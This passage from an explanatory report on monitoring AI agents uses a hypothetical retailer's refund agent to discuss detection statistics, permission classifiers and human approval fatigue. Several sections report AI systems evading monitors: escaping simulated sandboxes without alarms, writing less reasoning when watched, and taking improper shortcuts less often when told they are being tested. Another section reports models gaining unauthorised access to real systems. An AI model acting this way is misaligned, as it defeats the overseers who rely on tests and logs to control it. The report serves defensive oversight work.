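These figures hold only if the retailer knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier period of the same length, it needs about 1,800 days on each side of the change, or nearly ten years in all. By then the vendor would probably have retired the model. A vendor that could combine the records of 100 such retailers would need only nine days to detect a doubling across all of them, but it would probably miss a doubling at just one retailer.

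An empty record is also weak evidence. If $n$ cases pass without a deletion, the 95% upper bound on the true rate $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 90 days without a deletion, $n$ is 90,000 and the bound is one in 30,000, or about 12 deletions a year. Seeing no deletions in a quarter is therefore compatible with an average of one deleted account a month, even if the log and the sorter would have caught every deletion.

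Rare actions are hard to count but take little time to review. If the system deleted an account in one of every 100,000 cases, a manager who had to approve each deletion would receive fewer than four requests a year. The retailer could also remove the deletion tool. Both safeguards work only for actions that someone anticipated and that software can recognise.

With coding agents, recognising the action is the difficult part. The quick first stage of the classifier that Anthropic built for Claude Code's auto mode wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Adding the slower second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Over 10,000 ordinary calls, false alarms would fall from 850 to 40. At a minute each, the time a person would need to review them would fall from about 14 hours to 40 minutes.

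Anthropic avoids most of this problem by telling the agent that its action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

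### Reasons and consequences

The volume, mix and order of an agent's actions can stay the same while its reasons for acting, or the consequences, change. Suppose the refund agent used to pay for broken goods when the photograph showed damage, and now pays when the customer threatens a bad review. If the two groups of customers are the same size, all three measures can stay the same while different customers get the money. Similarly, the agent may send its weekly summary to the same mailing list as before, but outside contractors now receive it because an employee added them to the list.

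In both cases, the log entry for the action lacks the fact that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about people who approve agents' actions, and it applies equally to people who count those actions. Commands are especially uninformative. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so the log would show the same line before and after someone rewrote the script.

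Operators can record some consequences directly, such as which files changed and who received a message, but they need an experiment to learn why an agent acted. The retailer could replay 100 stored claims for broken goods, then replay them again with a threat added to each customer's message. If the agent pays 55 claims without the threat and 70 with it, threats influence its decisions. Repeating the experiment every quarter would show whether that gap was growing, even if the live totals stayed the same.

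Reading the agent's written reasoning is easier but is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

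One of those properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

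AISI also tested a monitor that saw models' actions but not their reasoning. AISI told the models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what an agent can do. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The test shows that a monitor can see all of an agent's actions and still miss their purpose, even when it is looking for that purpose. How often an agent would escape undetected at work remains unknown, because these models were following orders.

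### Activity outside the log

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

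That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic found the set in August while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

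The first search went wrong because Anthropic was mistaken about which records it needed. An operator can make the same mistake by monitoring only the agents on its official list, which would leave out employees' personal AI accounts. To find unlisted agents, the operator has to check records that its agents don't produce, such as network traffic to AI services and expense claims for subscriptions. Giving each agent its own login also helps, because other systems' logs then show which agent did what. If the payment company lists 552 refunds under an agent's login and the agent's log contains only 540, the operator needs to account for the other 12.

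An operator can't monitor other companies' systems this way. Suppose the retailer's agent files claims for lost parcels with a courier, whose own agent decides them. The courier's agent starts rejecting claims that include little evidence, and the retailer's agent responds by attaching each customer's full order history. The retailer sees its agent sending out more personal data and the courier sees better-documented claims, but neither can tell from its own log why the other's agent changed.

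Sharing full logs would help, but according to work cited by Rao and colleagues, they may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent. The retailer and the courier could instead exchange daily counts of claims and rejections, and the dates they updated their agents. Both agents could also put the same case number on every message about a claim, so the companies could reconstruct it together if it was disputed.

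### Behaviour in tests and at work

Some methods for finding a changed model or tracing a cause rely on test cases, and an agent may behave differently in a test than in real work. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

There is some evidence that thinking about a test can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on a single task designed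 to tempt the models.

If the effect is general, a set of invented refund cases may make the agent look more careful than it is. This matters less when the retailer compares one test run with the next, because both runs contain the same bias. But if a vendor's update made the model better at recognising tests, the test results would improve while customers saw no difference.

The retailer can make this less likely by building its test from real cases, with the names changed, and running them through the same harness and instructions as live work. It should also compare the test results with live results. If the agent settles 75% of live claims for broken goods but only 60% of closely matched test claims, the test does not reliably predict how it handles live work. Running the test with and without a line saying that it is a test, as peralice did, would show how much being told this changes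 the model's behaviour.

### When a measure becomes a target

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named Goodhart's law as a problem for monitoring. It usually means that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Suppose the retailer's directors order a manager to bring activity volume below 10%. The manager sends all 540 daily refunds to an employee, who clicks "approve" on each. Only the 60 refusals still take effect without approval, so activity volume falls from 60% to 6%, even though the same customers receive the same money.

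This can happen without anyone being dishonest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. Overseeing an agent is often more work than people can keep up with. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make the command's effect clear.

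*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Some chose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favourably, so practitioners are probably less careful than these figures suggest. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that an overall approval rate misses some careful review.

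Even people who consider every request may approve actions that nobody asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants whom the system asked about every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. The rate falls to 32% if we exclude a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would consider harmless.

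An automatic reviewer sent people in a second group ten actions, including all seven that went too far, and they approved 46.1%. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions it asked about. This figure is hard to compare with the others because people in the third group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

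*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a common argument about false alarms, which is that every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system that refers more actions to people can be less safe. It argues that by the three-hundredth routine approval, a tired reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action. In Yan's experiment, fewer requests didn't make people more careful, but 18 requests in one short session are too few to test the effects of fatigue. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic showed paid testers a dangerous command, and those who saw it after 50 or more requests refused it less often than those who saw it early in a session. The argument is probably right for an operator whose staff handle hundreds of requests a day. If so, each unnecessary request takes up a minute of their time and also leaves them less attentive to later requests.

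Approval times would expose an employee who clicks through all 540 refunds in 27 minutes, or three seconds each. But an employee can easily fake these times by leaving a request open while doing other work, so planting a few wrong refunds is a better test. The retailer should report both activity volume and the share of planted refunds the employee catches. Someone other than the manager should choose which refunds to plant, because that share can become a target too.
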